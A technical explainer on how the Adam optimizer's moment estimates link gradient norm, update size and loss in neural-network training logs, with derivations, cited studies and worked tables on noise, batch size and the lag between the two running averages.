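# How Adam's moment estimates link gradient norm, update size and loss in training logs

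## What Adam remembers and what training logs record

Adam, short for adaptive moment estimation, is an optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts a neural network's parameters. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced it in *Adam* as a method that needs only gradients and little memory. *When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?* (Kalra, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) calls it the go-to optimizer for modern models, though its memory use is now considered a drawback. Adam keeps two extra numbers for every parameter, or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters.

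At each training step, the program draws a mini-batch, a small sample of the training data, and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit that sample. For a language model, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. The program then computes the gradient, which has one slope for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Because each mini-batch is a different sample, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. The optimizer turns the mini-batch gradient into a change in the parameters, scaled by the learning rate.

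A training log records measurements of a run every step or every few steps. Three of them bear on how the optimizer is behaving: the gradient norm (how large the gradient is), the update size (how far the parameters move) and the loss. In a log, the gradient norm may jump, the update size may shift some steps later, and then the loss curve may bend. Some of these changes do cause later ones, but Adam also carries two averages of past gradients from step to step, and a change in these averages can affect several metrics after different delays. The metrics may then change one after another even though none of them causes the next change.

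### The two running averages

The first moment, m, is a running average of one parameter's past gradients. The second moment, v, is a running average of the squares of those gradients. (It is a plain mean of squares, so a gradient that holds steady at 3 gives a v of 9, even though it does not vary at all.) Writing g for the gradient and t for the step number, Kingma and Ba update the two as follows:

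mₜ = β1 · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) · gₜ

vₜ = β2 · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) · gₜ²

The decay rates β1 and β2 lie between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies the old average by β and gives the newest gradient the remaining weight, 1 − β. A gradient from k steps ago therefore has weight (1 − β)βᵏ, which shrinks with every step but never reaches zero.

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. The weights in v after t steps add up to 1 − β2ᵗ, and with β2 = 0.999 that sum is only about 0.095 after 100 steps. Adam corrects for this by dividing each average by the sum of its weights:

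m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β1ᵗ)  and  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β2ᵗ)

The correction matters most at the start of training. The chapter *Adam and AdamW* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates the first step of RMSProp, an older method that divides by the square root of v without correcting it. With β2 = 0.999, that step is 31.6 times the learning rate, while Adam's first step moves each parameter by exactly the learning rate, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient.

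Kingma and Ba derive the correction by assuming that the typical squared gradient stays the same over time. If it changes, an error term remains, but they argue that a suitable decay rate keeps this term small by giving old gradients little weight. The correction therefore only removes the bias from starting v at zero. If gradients grow or shrink during the run, v still lags behind them.

The update divides one corrected average by the square root of the other:

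θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here θ is the parameter, η the learning rate and ε a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. The ratio m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) is the normalized update. In ordinary training ε hardly matters because it is much smaller than typical gradients. In Dive into Deep Learning's measurements on TinyLM, a small language model, typical gradients ranged from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², at least ten thousand times larger than ε.

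The memory length of an average depends only on β. It is roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, and the gradients within that window account for a little under two thirds of the total weight. A gradient's weight halves every ln 2 / (−ln β) steps, which is called the half-life.

| Decay rate β | Memory length | Half-life | Weight of the newest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 13.5 steps | 5% |
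| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 0.1% |

Early in a run, the memory of the second-moment estimate is shorter than the table lists because Adam has few gradients to average. At step 100 with β2 = 0.999, the bias-corrected v̂ is close to a simple mean of the first 100 squared gradients.

Kingma and Ba recommended β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, but recommendations and defaults for β2 now vary. Dive into Deep Learning gives 0.95 as the setting for large language models. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* (2022), from the training library Composer, also defaults to 0.95, citing community best practice. OLMo-core, which the research institute Ai2 uses to train its OLMo language models, defaults to 0.999 for AdamW, the common variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate operation. Two runs that both use "AdamW with default settings" may therefore differ fiftyfold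 in the memory length of v.

Adam's moment estimates still reflect a gradient spike after the logged gradients have returned to normal. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, is 10 for a single step, and then returns to 1. With β1 = 0.9, the first moment jumps from 1 to 1.9 and is still 1.31 ten steps later. With β2 = 0.95, the second moment jumps from 1 to 5.95 and is 3.96 after the same ten steps. With β2 = 0.999, it rises only to 1.099 but is still 1.098 ten steps later.

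### What the three metrics measure, and when

The logged loss is normally computed on the current mini-batch, so it depends on which examples were sampled as well as on the network's weights.

The gradient norm is the length of the whole gradient vector, calculated as the square root of the sum of every parameter's squared gradient. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip grad norm* defines it as the total norm of all gradients "viewed as a single vector". The function clips the gradient, scaling all of it down when its norm exceeds a set threshold. Training logs usually record the norm from before clipping. In Kempner Institute's *Gradient utilities*, for example, the clipping function multiplies every gradient by the smaller of 1 and the threshold divided by the norm, then returns the original norm for the log.

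Adam's averages receive the gradient after clipping, whereas the logged norm is measured before it. If the clipping threshold is 1 and the gradient has norm 5, the log shows 5, but the gradient that enters m is a fifth of its original size, and its square, which enters v, is a twenty-fifth. Above the threshold, the logged norm is therefore larger than the norm of the gradient Adam receives. The norm also omits the gradient's sign, which affects m. Gradients that alternate between +1 and −1 have the same norm as gradients that stay at +1, but the alternating ones nearly cancel in m.

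Update size is the least standardized of the three metrics. Here it means the root mean square of the normalized update over parameters, before multiplication by the learning rate. Composer logs the vector length of each layer's step, including the learning rate and a weight-decay term. Vector length is the root mean square times the square root of the number of parameters, so in a layer of a million parameters it is a thousand times the root mean square. Composer's value also changes with the learning-rate schedule, even if the normalized update stays constant.

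Most optimizers do not keep the update after applying it. The advice in *Monitor optimizer step*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, is to copy the parameters before a step and subtract the copy from the new parameters afterwards. *Dive into Deep Learning* does this with TinyLM. After 500 training steps, the root-mean-square change in a single step, divided by the learning rate, was between 0.12 and 0.27 for eight groups of parameters, although the groups' gradients differed in size by a factor of about 15.

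In OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.trainer*, the trainer runs the batch forward and backward through the network to compute the loss and gradient, then calls the optimizer. The loss and gradient norm at step t therefore describe the network before update t. That update can affect the loss only from step t + 1 onward, when the program measures it on a new mini-batch. If update size and loss correlate within the same row of the log, the update cannot be the cause.

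Sometimes a logged value directly affects the update, as the gradient norm does in clipping. The optimizer in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer* checks the current loss and gradient norm before it changes any parameters. If either is more than six standard deviations above its average over the previous 128 steps, the optimizer skips the step, making the update size zero.

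### Whether logs leave the moments out

By default, training logs mostly omit Adam's moment estimates and update size. The console list in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.console_logger* includes several losses, the total gradient norm, the learning rate, whether the optimizer skipped the step, memory use and speed, but not update size or either moment. This is weak evidence on its own, because the console shows only some of the metrics that the trainer collects.

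Kempner Institute's *Metrics and profiling* is better evidence because it lists everything that another current library, KempnerForge, records by default, including what it sends to outside logging services. KempnerForge records loss, gradient norm, learning rate, throughput and memory use, but again neither moments nor update size. NVIDIA's *Logging and Monitoring*, the guide for its library Megatron Bridge, says that the standard summary line includes losses and learning rates. Users can also turn on the gradient norm and the parameter norm, but the guide lists no option for Adam's moments. Hugging Face's Trainer seems to log even less. The log line that a user posted in *How can I get the trainer to log steps in dictionary?* contains only loss, gradient norm, learning rate and epoch.

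Some tools record more, such as Composer's OptimizerMonitor add-on. According to MosaicML's *OptimizerMonitor*, the add-on logs the norms of the gradient, the first moment, the weights and the update for each layer, every ten batches by default. MosaicML warns that this may slow the training of large models, because the add-on has to go through all the model's parameters. The add-on doesn't log the second moment, which has a longer memory than the first. An earlier version of the same page listed the norm of the second moment's square root, but the current optimizer code reports only the four norms.

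MindSpore Transformers, a library built on Huawei's MindSpore framework, can log the norms of m and v for each parameter tensor. According to MindSpore's *Training Metrics Monitoring*, this logging is off by default and greatly lengthens training. The guide to the library's newer dynamic-graph mode, MindSpore's *Training Metric Monitoring and Profiling*, covers gradient norms and losses but no longer lists the moments.

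The clearest exception is what appears to be a copy of Ai2's earlier OLMo optimizer code, which zehui127 posted on Hugging Face as *test_omni0 / optim.py*. It could collect the minimum, maximum, average and norm of both moments for every parameter tensor. A comment in the file also helps explain why logs include the gradient norm far more often than the moments: clipping needs the gradient norm anyway, so recording it takes almost no extra computation.

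Even a log with the norms of Adam's first moments and of the square roots of its second moments would not be enough to reconstruct the update size, because Adam divides parameter by parameter. Suppose two parameters have first moments of 0.1 and 0.01, and the square roots of their second moments are 1 and 0.01. Their normalized updates are 0.1 and 1, which gives a root-mean-square update size of 0.71. Dividing the first norm by the second gives 0.10.

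Checkpoints, the files from which a run can resume, store the moments. NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.distrib optimizer* writes m and v to a separate checkpoint file, and OLMo-core restores the optimizer's state when it continues an interrupted run. But checkpoints are usually far apart, and with a half-life of 6.6 steps, a gradient loses almost all of its weight in the first moment between them. The log can also be too coarse to track m. KempnerForge writes an entry every ten steps by default, so a gradient loses more than half of its weight in m between entries.

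### Prediction, cause and what lies between

A lagged correlation is a correlation between one quantity now and another some time later. For example, rain in the hills today correlates with the height of the river in town tomorrow. In a training log, a lagged correlation might pair the gradient norm at each step with the loss 20 steps later.

Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a stricter test of prediction. X "Granger-causes" Y if past values of X improve forecasts of Y beyond what Y's own past already gives. This doesn't show that X causes Y. For example, umbrellas Granger-cause rain because people who have read the forecast carry them in the morning, so counting umbrellas improves a prediction of afternoon rain based on yesterday's weather alone.

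A hidden common cause is an unrecorded variable that affects two recorded ones and so makes them correlate. When a cold front arrives, a thin-walled shed cools within an hour, and the brick house beside it cools by evening. Someone with a thermometer in each building but none outdoors would find that the shed's temperature predicts the house's well, and might conclude that the shed was cooling the house.

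A mediator is a variable through which one quantity affects another. For example, turning up a thermostat warms a room through the radiator. Shutting off the radiator would show that it is the mediator, because the thermostat would then have no effect.

Adam's moments can be both mediators and common causes. A gradient spike at step 100 changes m and v, which change the updates that follow, so the moments mediate a real effect of the gradient. The updates at steps 110 and 120 both still contain a share of that spike, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. For that pair, the moments are a common cause that the log doesn't record.

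## How the two averages set the size of an update

Adam builds both of its averages from the same gradients, so much of what makes gradients large or small cancels when it divides m by the square root of v. The steady case, in which the mean and the noise of each parameter's gradient stay the same from step to step, shows most simply what remains. (Gradients that grow or shrink during a run add a further effect, because m and v have different memory lengths.)

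### A constant factor cancels

Suppose every gradient in a run were c times larger. The first moment would grow by a factor of c, the second by c², and the square root of the second by c again. Kingma and Ba write the result as follows:

(c · m̂) / √(c² · v̂) = m̂ / √v̂

Multiplying the loss by 1,000 would therefore make the logged gradient norms 1,000 times larger without changing the steps the parameters take. A gradient norm of 0.2 in one run and 2 in another is no evidence that the second run takes larger steps.

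The factor can also differ between parameters, since Adam scales each parameter's update separately. This helps explain why the parameter groups in TinyLM had similar update sizes despite very different gradients.

Two settings limit the cancellation because each has a fixed scale. The first is ε, which matters only for tiny gradients. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, equal to ε, the update is half as large as it would be without ε. The second is the clipping threshold, which larger gradients exceed more often. The effect of clipping would also cancel if it shrank every gradient by the same factor, but that factor usually changes from step to step.

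### The size of a typical update

We can model each gradient of a single parameter as a fixed mean μ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The mean is the slope that persists across mini-batches, and the noise comes from the choice of examples.

The second moment then settles around μ² + σ², the average squared gradient. The first moment settles around μ, but it still carries some noise, because it averages only a limited number of gradients. The variance of that leftover noise is σ² times the sum of the squared weights in m:

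s² = (1 − β1)² · (1 + β1² + β1⁴ + …) = (1 − β1) / (1 + β1)

With β1 = 0.9, s² is 1/19, so m is about as noisy as a plain mean of 19 gradients. The average square of m is μ² + σ²s². Dividing by the average of v and taking the square root gives the typical size of the normalized update:

update size ≈ √[(μ² + σ²s²) / (μ² + σ²)]

Su Jianlin (2025) derives this formula in *Why is Adam's Update RMS 0.2?*. The decay rate β2 does not appear in it because v has the same average value whatever its memory length. *Ada2MS* (2026), a paper on a different optimizer, reaches the same limits. It shows that AdamW's update size rises steadily with the signal-to-noise ratio, from s for pure noise to 1 for a gradient without noise.

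| Mean relative to noise, μ/σ | Update size, β1 = 0.9 | Update size, β1 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No noise | 1 | 1 |

The derivation takes one shortcut: it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. To check it, Su simulated 10,000 parameters for 2,000 steps with gradients of pure noise, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. The update size came out at about 0.225, against 0.229 from the formula. The small gap arises because m and v share their gradients, so an unusually large m tends to come with an unusually large v. In further simulations the formula fitted almost exactly for β2 of 0.9 or more, and less well as the signal grew. (The English translation of Su's post has update size rising with β1. The formula has it falling, since a longer memory cancels more noise.)

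Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi derived the pure-noise result before Su's post, in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), while studying weight decay. They assumed that noise dominates the gradient and that the parameters follow a random walk. Their expression, η√(C(1 − β1)/(1 + β1)), gives the length of the update vector for C parameters, including the learning rate η. Dividing it by η√C gives s. In a follow-up post on kexue.fm, *Asymptotic Estimation of Weight RMS for AdamW*, Su credits a reader with pointing out the earlier result.

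### What language-model runs show

Su wanted to explain why, in language-model runs with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, update size stayed almost entirely between 0.2 and 0.3 after warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. Models of different sizes behaved alike. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a report from Moonshot AI, gives a somewhat wider range, usually 0.2 to 0.4, but Su worked on both, so the observations are not independent. *StoSignSGD* (2026) reports a separate measurement of about 0.2 from fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers.

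The typical size of Adam's updates is consistent enough for engineers to rely on. Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, does not keep a second moment, and the size of its raw updates depends on the shape of the matrix. Liu and colleagues rescale those updates to a root mean square of 0.2 so that a learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW also work for Muon. PyTorch offers the same adjustment as an option called "match_rms_adamw".

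The size of m̂/√v̂ is far below 1 because noise mostly cancels in m, which averages signed gradients, but cannot cancel in v, which averages their squares. Kingma and Ba expected the ratio to be close to ±1 in common situations. Liu and colleagues also put its theoretical value at around 1, and attribute the lower values in practice to ε and to β1 being smaller than β2. Su's analysis makes that explanation doubtful. The formula would still give 0.229 if β2 were lowered to 0.9 to match β1, and ε is normally far too small to matter.

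### What update size measures

In the steady case, update size depends on how consistent a parameter's gradients are, not on their magnitude. It is 1 for a parameter whose gradients are 0.001 and always have the same sign, and 0.23 for a parameter whose gradients are around 10 with random signs.

Solving the formula for the signal-to-noise ratio gives a way to estimate it from a log that includes update size, written here as u:

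μ² / σ² ≈ (u² − s²) / (1 − u²)

With β1 = 0.9, an update size of 0.3 corresponds to a ratio of 0.04, or a mean about a fifth as large as the noise. An update size of 0.25 corresponds to a ratio of 0.01. For optimizers that have no second moment, Su suggests replacing u with the norm of m divided by the norm of the gradient. Composer's OptimizerMonitor logs both norms for each layer, so its users could estimate the ratio without recording v.

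The estimate is unreliable near the pure-noise level, where real runs mostly are. An update size of 0.2 gives a negative ratio, which is impossible, so one of the assumptions must fail there, probably the assumption that gradients are independent between steps. Gradients that alternate between +1 and −1 give an update size of only about 0.05, well below the level for random signs. Gradients that keep their direction for tens of steps increase the update size and look like signal, even if they average to zero over a thousand steps. Whether a gradient counts as consistent therefore depends on the memory length of m.

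Averaging over parameters is another weak point, because update size gives each parameter equal weight, whereas vector norms give more weight to parameters with large gradients. Suppose half of a network's parameters have gradients that are pure noise, and the other half have gradients whose mean equals their noise. With β1 = 0.9, the combined update size is 0.54, and the inverted formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.33. But if the gradients in the second half are also ten times larger, the ratio calculated from the lengths of the whole mean and noise vectors is 0.99.

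In real networks, the signal-to-noise ratio differs between parts of the model. *MoLS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in five functional groups of LLaMA language models: the embeddings that represent input words, two groups of attention weights, the feed-forward layers and the output head. The attention weights that carry content between positions (the value and output projections) generally had a high ratio, while embeddings and the output head often had a low one after an initial transient. Embeddings have a low ratio partly because a word's embedding receives a gradient only when the word occurs in the batch, so for most embeddings most gradients are zero. The ratios changed during training, but the differences between groups persisted.

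Wen and colleagues isolate the part of the update that comes from the mean gradient. Its size is |μ| / √(μ² + σ²). When the mean μ is a tenth of the noise σ, this part is about 0.10 in a typical update of 0.25. Doubling the mean nearly doubles this part, to 0.20, but raises the whole update only to 0.30. The distance each step moves the parameters in a consistent direction can therefore change a lot while the update-size curve stays nearly flat.

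The same arithmetic limits what Kingma and Ba called automatic annealing. They loosely called m̂/√v̂ a signal-to-noise ratio and expected it to shrink near an optimum, making the steps smaller. It does shrink, but with β1 = 0.9, independent noise alone keeps the update size at 0.23, so losing the signal entirely reduces the steps by a factor of 4.4 at most.

### The largest possible step

Individual updates can be much larger than the typical one. Kingma and Ba show that a single parameter's update, divided by the learning rate, is at most (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) if 1 − β1 is greater than √(1 − β2), and at most 1 otherwise. With β1 = 0.9, the bound is 3.16 for β2 = 0.999 and 1 for β2 = 0.95.

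According to Kingma and Ba, the higher bound applies only under the most extreme sparsity, when a parameter's gradient has been zero at every step before the current one. This can happen with the embedding of a rare word. When the word first occurs, its gradient g makes m equal to 0.1g and √v equal to 0.032g, so their ratio is 3.16. Bias correction makes the update smaller early in a run. A word that first occurs at step 100 gets a normalized update of 0.98, while one that first occurs at step 10,000 gets the full 3.16.

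These bounds turn out to be too low for some sequences of gradients. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, derive the exact worst case for m²/v, which over a long run approaches

β2(1 − β1)² / [(1 − β2)(β2 − β1²)]

as long as β1² is smaller than β2. Taking the square root gives a largest normalized update of 7.3 for β2 = 0.999 and 1.16 for β2 = 0.95, both with β1 = 0.9. The sequence that reaches 7.3 is a gradient that keeps its sign and grows by 11% at every step, so it lies outside the steady case. With steady noise, even an update of 1 is rare, since it is more than four times the typical size.

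### When the two memories are equal

The worst case is exactly 1 only when β1 = β2. Zhou and colleagues prove that v can never fall below m² when the decay rates are equal, and that for any unequal pair, some sequence of gradients brings v below m².

When β1 = β2 (tied Adam), m and v give each past gradient the same weight. For any set of weights that add up to one, the weighted average of the squares equals the square of the weighted average plus the weighted variance. The post *Is the Optimal Hyperparameter for the Adam Optimizer β1 = β2?* uses this identity to show that Adam's bias-corrected v̂ equals m̂² plus the weighted variance of past gradients around m̂. In *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, Orvieto and Gower (2025) therefore interpret v − m² as a running estimate of the gradient's variance. Zhou and colleagues report that Orvieto and Gower also found that tied Adam keeps much of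 Adam's usual behavior in language-model training.

The update then has a simple form. Its sign is the sign of m, and its size depends only on how large the estimated variance is compared with m². Zhou and colleagues write it as

m / √v = sign(m) / √(1 + β/(1 − β) · y), where y = (1 − β)/β · (v − m²)/m²

A large y means that recent gradients were inconsistent, which shrinks the update. A larger β averages m over more steps, which cancels more noise and makes the raw ratio larger for the same gradients. The factor (1 − β)/β removes this effect, so values of y are comparable between runs with different β.

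Zhou and colleagues recorded how y was distributed over parameters in three kinds of training: pretraining of Pythia-160M, supervised fine-tuning of Pythia-1B, and reinforcement learning from human feedback on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They ran each with β at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. In every setting, most values were below ten, with a long tail of very large ones, and the distribution over millions of parameters was nearly the same in early, middle and late training. An individual parameter's y is not stable, because it briefly becomes enormous whenever the parameter's first moment passes through zero.

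Pure noise would produce almost the same distribution. If the mean gradient is zero, m is approximately a normal random variable, and y is close to 2/Z², where Z is a standard normal variable. The measured distributions stayed near this curve over a broad range, which is consistent with most parameters having a mean gradient much smaller than the noise. But this stability is weak evidence about the size of the signal. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the curve hardly moves for shifts of up to 0.2 in Z, which at β = 0.9 corresponds to a mean of about 5% of the noise. Below that level, the signal could double or halve without visibly changing y.

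Zhou and colleagues' analysis agrees closely with Su's. They calculate that, under the pure-noise curve, a constant y of 3.36 would give the right average attenuation at β = 0.9. Putting that value into their formula gives an average absolute update of 0.18. Su's simulation gives a root mean square of 0.225. For a normal distribution, the average absolute value is 80% of the root mean square, so Su's result also corresponds to an average absolute update of 0.18.

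Training also appears to tolerate an approximate value of y. When Zhou and colleagues stored y as one of only 16 values, the final validation loss of a 160-million-parameter Pythia-style model rose from 3.342 to 3.347 at β = 0.95. When they replaced y with a constant of 3 or 5 in a 20-million-parameter model, the best learning rates stayed close to Adam's. Signum, an optimizer that uses only the sign of m, needed lower learning rates as β rose. The steady formula would lead us to expect this, because Adam's updates shrink with a longer first-moment memory and Signum's do not. The full comparisons covered language models of up to a billion parameters.

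### How batch size changes the noise

A larger batch makes gradients more consistent. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) explains that averaging B independent example gradients divides their covariance by B. The mean stays the same, so μ/σ grows with the square root of the batch size.

A larger batch then lowers the gradient norm and raises the update size. The expected squared norm is the squared length of the mean gradient plus the noise variance, and only the noise variance falls as the batch grows. The table applies both formulas, with β1 = 0.9, to a network in which every parameter's mean gradient is a tenth of its noise at the original batch size.

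| Batch size | Gradient norm, relative to the original | Update size |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 times larger | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 16 times larger | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 100 times larger | 0.14 | 0.73 |

If the batch size increases partway through a run, the log can show the gradient norm falling while the update size rises, even though the smaller norm does not cause the larger updates.

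The noise level of real batches is less certain. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradient noise scale in 433 AdamW training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators. The noise scale is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. It is also the batch size at which signal and noise are equally strong. For GPT-style language models it reached about a million tokens. With that figure and β1 = 0.9, the steady formula gives an update size of about 0.40 for a batch of 131,000 tokens and 0.73 for a batch of a million.

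Those values are well above the 0.2 to 0.3 that Su observed, and Su writes that the signal-to-noise ratio rarely gets as high as 1 in actual training. The two measures differ in ways that could explain the gap. Parameters with large gradients dominate the noise scale, while all parameters count equally toward update size. The noise scale also compares gradients at a single point in training, whereas m averages them as the parameters move. A part of the true gradient that reverses every few steps therefore counts as signal in the noise scale but cancels in m. Learning rate also matters, since Aach and colleagues found that raising it by factors of 8 and 16 at a fixed batch size changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. OpenGNS contains losses and noise scales but no update sizes, so its data cannot show which explanation is right.

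The steady formula also gives a simple argument for the common rule of raising Adam's learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When noise dominates, a batch four times larger leaves the update size almost unchanged but doubles the part that comes from the mean gradient. The run also takes a quarter as many steps over the same amount of data, so it makes half as much consistent progress unless the learning rate is doubled. Dang and colleagues list several derivations of this rule for AdamW, but their experiments, which used Muon for weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining parameters, did not always support it. The best rule they found for image classification did raise AdamW's learning rate this way, but the best one for language-model pretraining left it unchanged and shortened the memory of v.

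## How update size responds late to a change in gradient size

In the steady case, update size does not depend on gradient size. It does respond when gradient size changes, because m adjusts in fewer steps than √v. Updates are therefore larger than usual while gradients grow and smaller while they shrink. This part of the normalized update is the magnitude lag, and it can last long after the logged gradient norm has settled at a new level.

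Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, isolate it in a formula. For a parameter whose gradient g keeps its sign,

m / √v = sign(g) · [1 + (τ2 − τ1) · δ] + remainder

Here τ1 and τ2 are the memory lengths of m and v, and δ is the relative change in gradient size per step. A δ of 0.001 means the gradient grows by 0.1% per step.

### Where the lag term comes from

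The derivation treats training as continuous in time. The two averages then follow

τ1 · dm/dt = g − m  and  τ2 · dv/dt = g² − v

so each average moves toward its current input, and moves more slowly the longer its memory. Gould and Tanaka (2024), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization*, had already used equations of this kind, and their continuous solution closely followed the paths of 16 randomly chosen parameters in a real transformer.

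An average that chases a steadily changing input ends up behind it by about τ steps' worth of change. For the first moment, this gives

m ≈ g − τ1 · dg/dt = g · (1 − τ1δ)

The squared gradient changes at twice the relative rate of the gradient itself, so v ≈ g² · (1 − 2τ2δ). Taking the square root halves the correction again:

√v ≈ |g| · (1 − τ2δ)

Dividing m by √v and dropping products of small terms leaves sign(g) · [1 + (τ2 − τ1)δ].

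The average m reflects the gradient's size about τ1 steps ago, and √v reflects its size about τ2 steps ago. With tied memories (τ1 = τ2), both lag by the same number of steps, so a steady drift in gradient size cancels when the update divides m by √v.

Each of Adam's averages lags its input by β/(1 − β) steps, which is 9 steps for β = 0.9, 19 for 0.95 and 999 for 0.999. Suppose a gradient grows by 0.01% per step, or about 10% over 1,000 steps. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the second average lags 990 steps more than the first, so the updates should be about 990 × 0.01% = 9.9% larger than normal. Computing the two averages exactly gives 9.4%. With β2 = 0.95, the same growth enlarges the updates by only 0.1%.

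The remainder comes from three sources: the weight the averages still give to gradients from before the period in question, which decays over time; any change in δ; and the error from simplifying the square root and the division. All three are small only if the gradient changes little within the averaging window of v. At 0.1% growth per step and β2 = 0.999, the lag term predicts updates 1.99 times normal, but the exact figure is 1.72. For shrinking gradients, the approximation can fail altogether. With β2 = 0.999, √v can fall by at most 0.05% per step, so if the gradient shrinks faster than that, the denominator lags further and further behind it and the updates keep getting smaller.

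The lag is also weaker early in a run, when the memory of the bias-corrected v is still short.

### The lag in a small trained network

Fernández-Hernández and colleagues tested whether the lag term matters for real gradients by training a 3,466-parameter network on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals. Each run took 1,500 steps and used the full training set at every step, so the gradients had no mini-batch noise. They trained the network with all nine combinations of three β1 values and three β2 values, using three random seeds for each, and stored the whole gradient before every update.

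For these discrete steps, they calculated the lag as the difference between two running averages of the logarithm of gradient size, one with decay rate β1 and one with β2. This version has no adjustable parameters. They then split each normalized update into its sign, the lag and a remainder, and compared the total absolute size of the three parts.

| β1, β2 | Sign | Magnitude lag | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
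| 0.9, 0.9 | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 0.9, 0.99 | 62.5% | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| 0.9, 0.999 | 41.6% | 45.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.99, 0.99 | 74.4% | 0% | 25.6% |
| 0.99, 0.999 | 46.7% | 43.1% | 10.2% |
| 0.999, 0.999 | 75.4% | 0% | 24.6% |

The lag term is zero by definition when the decay rates are equal, because the two running averages are then identical, so the rows with unequal rates are the real test. In those rows, the remainder stayed between 10% and 13%, and the lag term pointed in the same direction as the update's departure from the plain sign in more than 99% of cases. At (0.9, 0.999), the lag term accounted for 64% of the squared departure. Setting the rates equal did not reduce every update to its sign, however, since the remainder was still a quarter of the total with both rates at 0.99.

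These figures cover only parameters whose gradient had kept the same sign for the previous 1,000 steps, which also limits them to the last third of each run. When the team required only six steps of constant sign, the lag's share at (0.9, 0.999) fell slightly, to 40%, but the part of the squared departure it explained dropped to 38.5%. The lag term therefore describes parameters with long, consistent trends well and the rest less accurately.

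Mini-batch training has far fewer such parameters. An update size of 0.3 implies that a parameter's mean gradient is about a fifth of its noise. At that ratio, if the noise is normal and independent between steps, six gradients in a row share a sign only about 4% of the time, and a thousand in a row almost never do. The Digits experiment shows that the mechanism operates on real gradients, but its 45% figure is not an estimate of the lag's share in a language-model run.

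### Smoother updates with tied memories

Fernández-Hernández and colleagues also looked for a visible effect in six ordinary training tasks on image classifiers and language models. They measured the length of the normalized update vector at every step, smoothed it over 200 steps and averaged the size of its step-to-step changes. They then checked which β2 gave the smoothest curve for each β1 and seed.

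The tied setting won every comparison in four of the tasks. It won 80% of comparisons for ResNet18, an image classifier, and 78% for T5, a language model trained to answer questions. For NanoGPT, a small language model trained on the SlimPajama text collection, the average change at β1 = 0.9 was 0.50 with β2 = 0.9, 0.85 with β2 = 0.99 and 1.17 with β2 = 0.999. The NanoGPT task had only one seed.

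Some of these comparisons were easy for the tied setting to win because the alternatives put no bound on the size of Adam's updates. This happens when β2 is smaller than β1², and Gould and Tanaka found that the largest update in a 30-million-parameter transformer then grew exponentially, at almost exactly the rate their theory predicted. Every untied alternative in the three-value grid fell into this region when β1 was 0.999. The comparisons with β1 = 0.9 are more informative because the alternatives had the usual order, with β2 larger than β1. Averaged over seeds, the tied setting gave the smoothest updates in four of the six tasks. Updates were slightly smoother at β2 = 0.99 for T5 and at β2 = 0.968 for ResNet18.

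The result also depends on whether the measure is smoothed. Without smoothing, the tied setting won only 33% of the ResNet18 comparisons and 56% of the NanoGPT comparisons on WikiText. Smoother updates fit the theory, but Fernández-Hernández and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms can also produce them.

### A tenfold rise that lasts

A sudden, permanent change in gradient size shows how long the delay can be. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derive an exact formula for it. If a gradient has been constant for a long time and then becomes k times larger, the normalized update after n steps at the new size is

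[β1ⁿ + k(1 − β1ⁿ)] / √[β2ⁿ + k²(1 − β2ⁿ)]

The table applies the formula to a tenfold rise in gradient size with β1 = 0.9. Each figure in it is a multiple of the normal update size before the change. The figures in this example and the next two are illustrations calculated from closed formulas, not measurements from training.

| Steps at the new size | β2 = 0.999 | β2 = 0.95 | β2 = 0.9 (tied) |
|---|---|---|---|
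| 1 | 1.81 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 4.87 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 17 | 5.20 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

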